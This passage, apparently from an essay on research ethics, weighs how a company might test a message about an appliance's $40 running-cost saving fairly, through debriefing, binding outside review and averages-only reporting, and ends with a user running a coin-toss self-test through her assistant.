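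The company can tell the comparison group about the saving as soon as they have chosen, and let anyone who bought the standard appliance exchange it. This removes most of the $350 loss. It doesn't affect the initial comparison of purchases, provided that users don't expect the later message and postpone their decision. The company could also wait until after the follow-up survey, which would keep the comparison group uninformed for another month. For a fact about running costs, that delay does little harm if users can still exchange the appliance.

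Outside review can improve the evidence if reviewers approve the facts, outcomes and analysis in advance and the company has to publish the results whatever they are. The company could then no longer report only the messages that raised sales. Reviewers need the power to refuse permission, as the Zurich case shows, and somebody other than the company should choose them.

A ban on using the results for sales would leave the experiment intact, but outsiders would find it hard to enforce. The company's recommendation software could learn from the same data which users are inattentive, even if the sales team never received a list of them. It would be safer for an outside research group to hold the individual records, delete them after the follow-up and give the company only the averages. The group could still check whether the message works differently for older and younger users, but nobody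 could later check whether a particular person's bias was stable.

For a low-stakes fact such as the $40 saving, a company could defensibly test the message on volunteers if it promptly told the comparison group what had been withheld, accepted binding outside review and reported only averages. The evidence would be weaker than from a secret test on all users, but good enough to show whether stating the saving helps the kind of people who volunteer. The company could then give the message to all users and watch for complaints or returned appliances. None of this would justify classifying individuals who had not asked for it.

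A user who wants to know her own weaknesses could ask her assistant to test her. Before each suitable purchase, the assistant would toss a coin and show her the running costs only if it landed heads. Only she would see the results. The calculations in the previous section suggest that she might need a dozen or more purchases, and few households make that many large ones in a year. She would also know about the test, so she might start checking running costs whenever the assistant left them out, which would make her look more attentive than she usually is. Motivated believers have a reason not to sign up, and present-biased people may keep putting it off.
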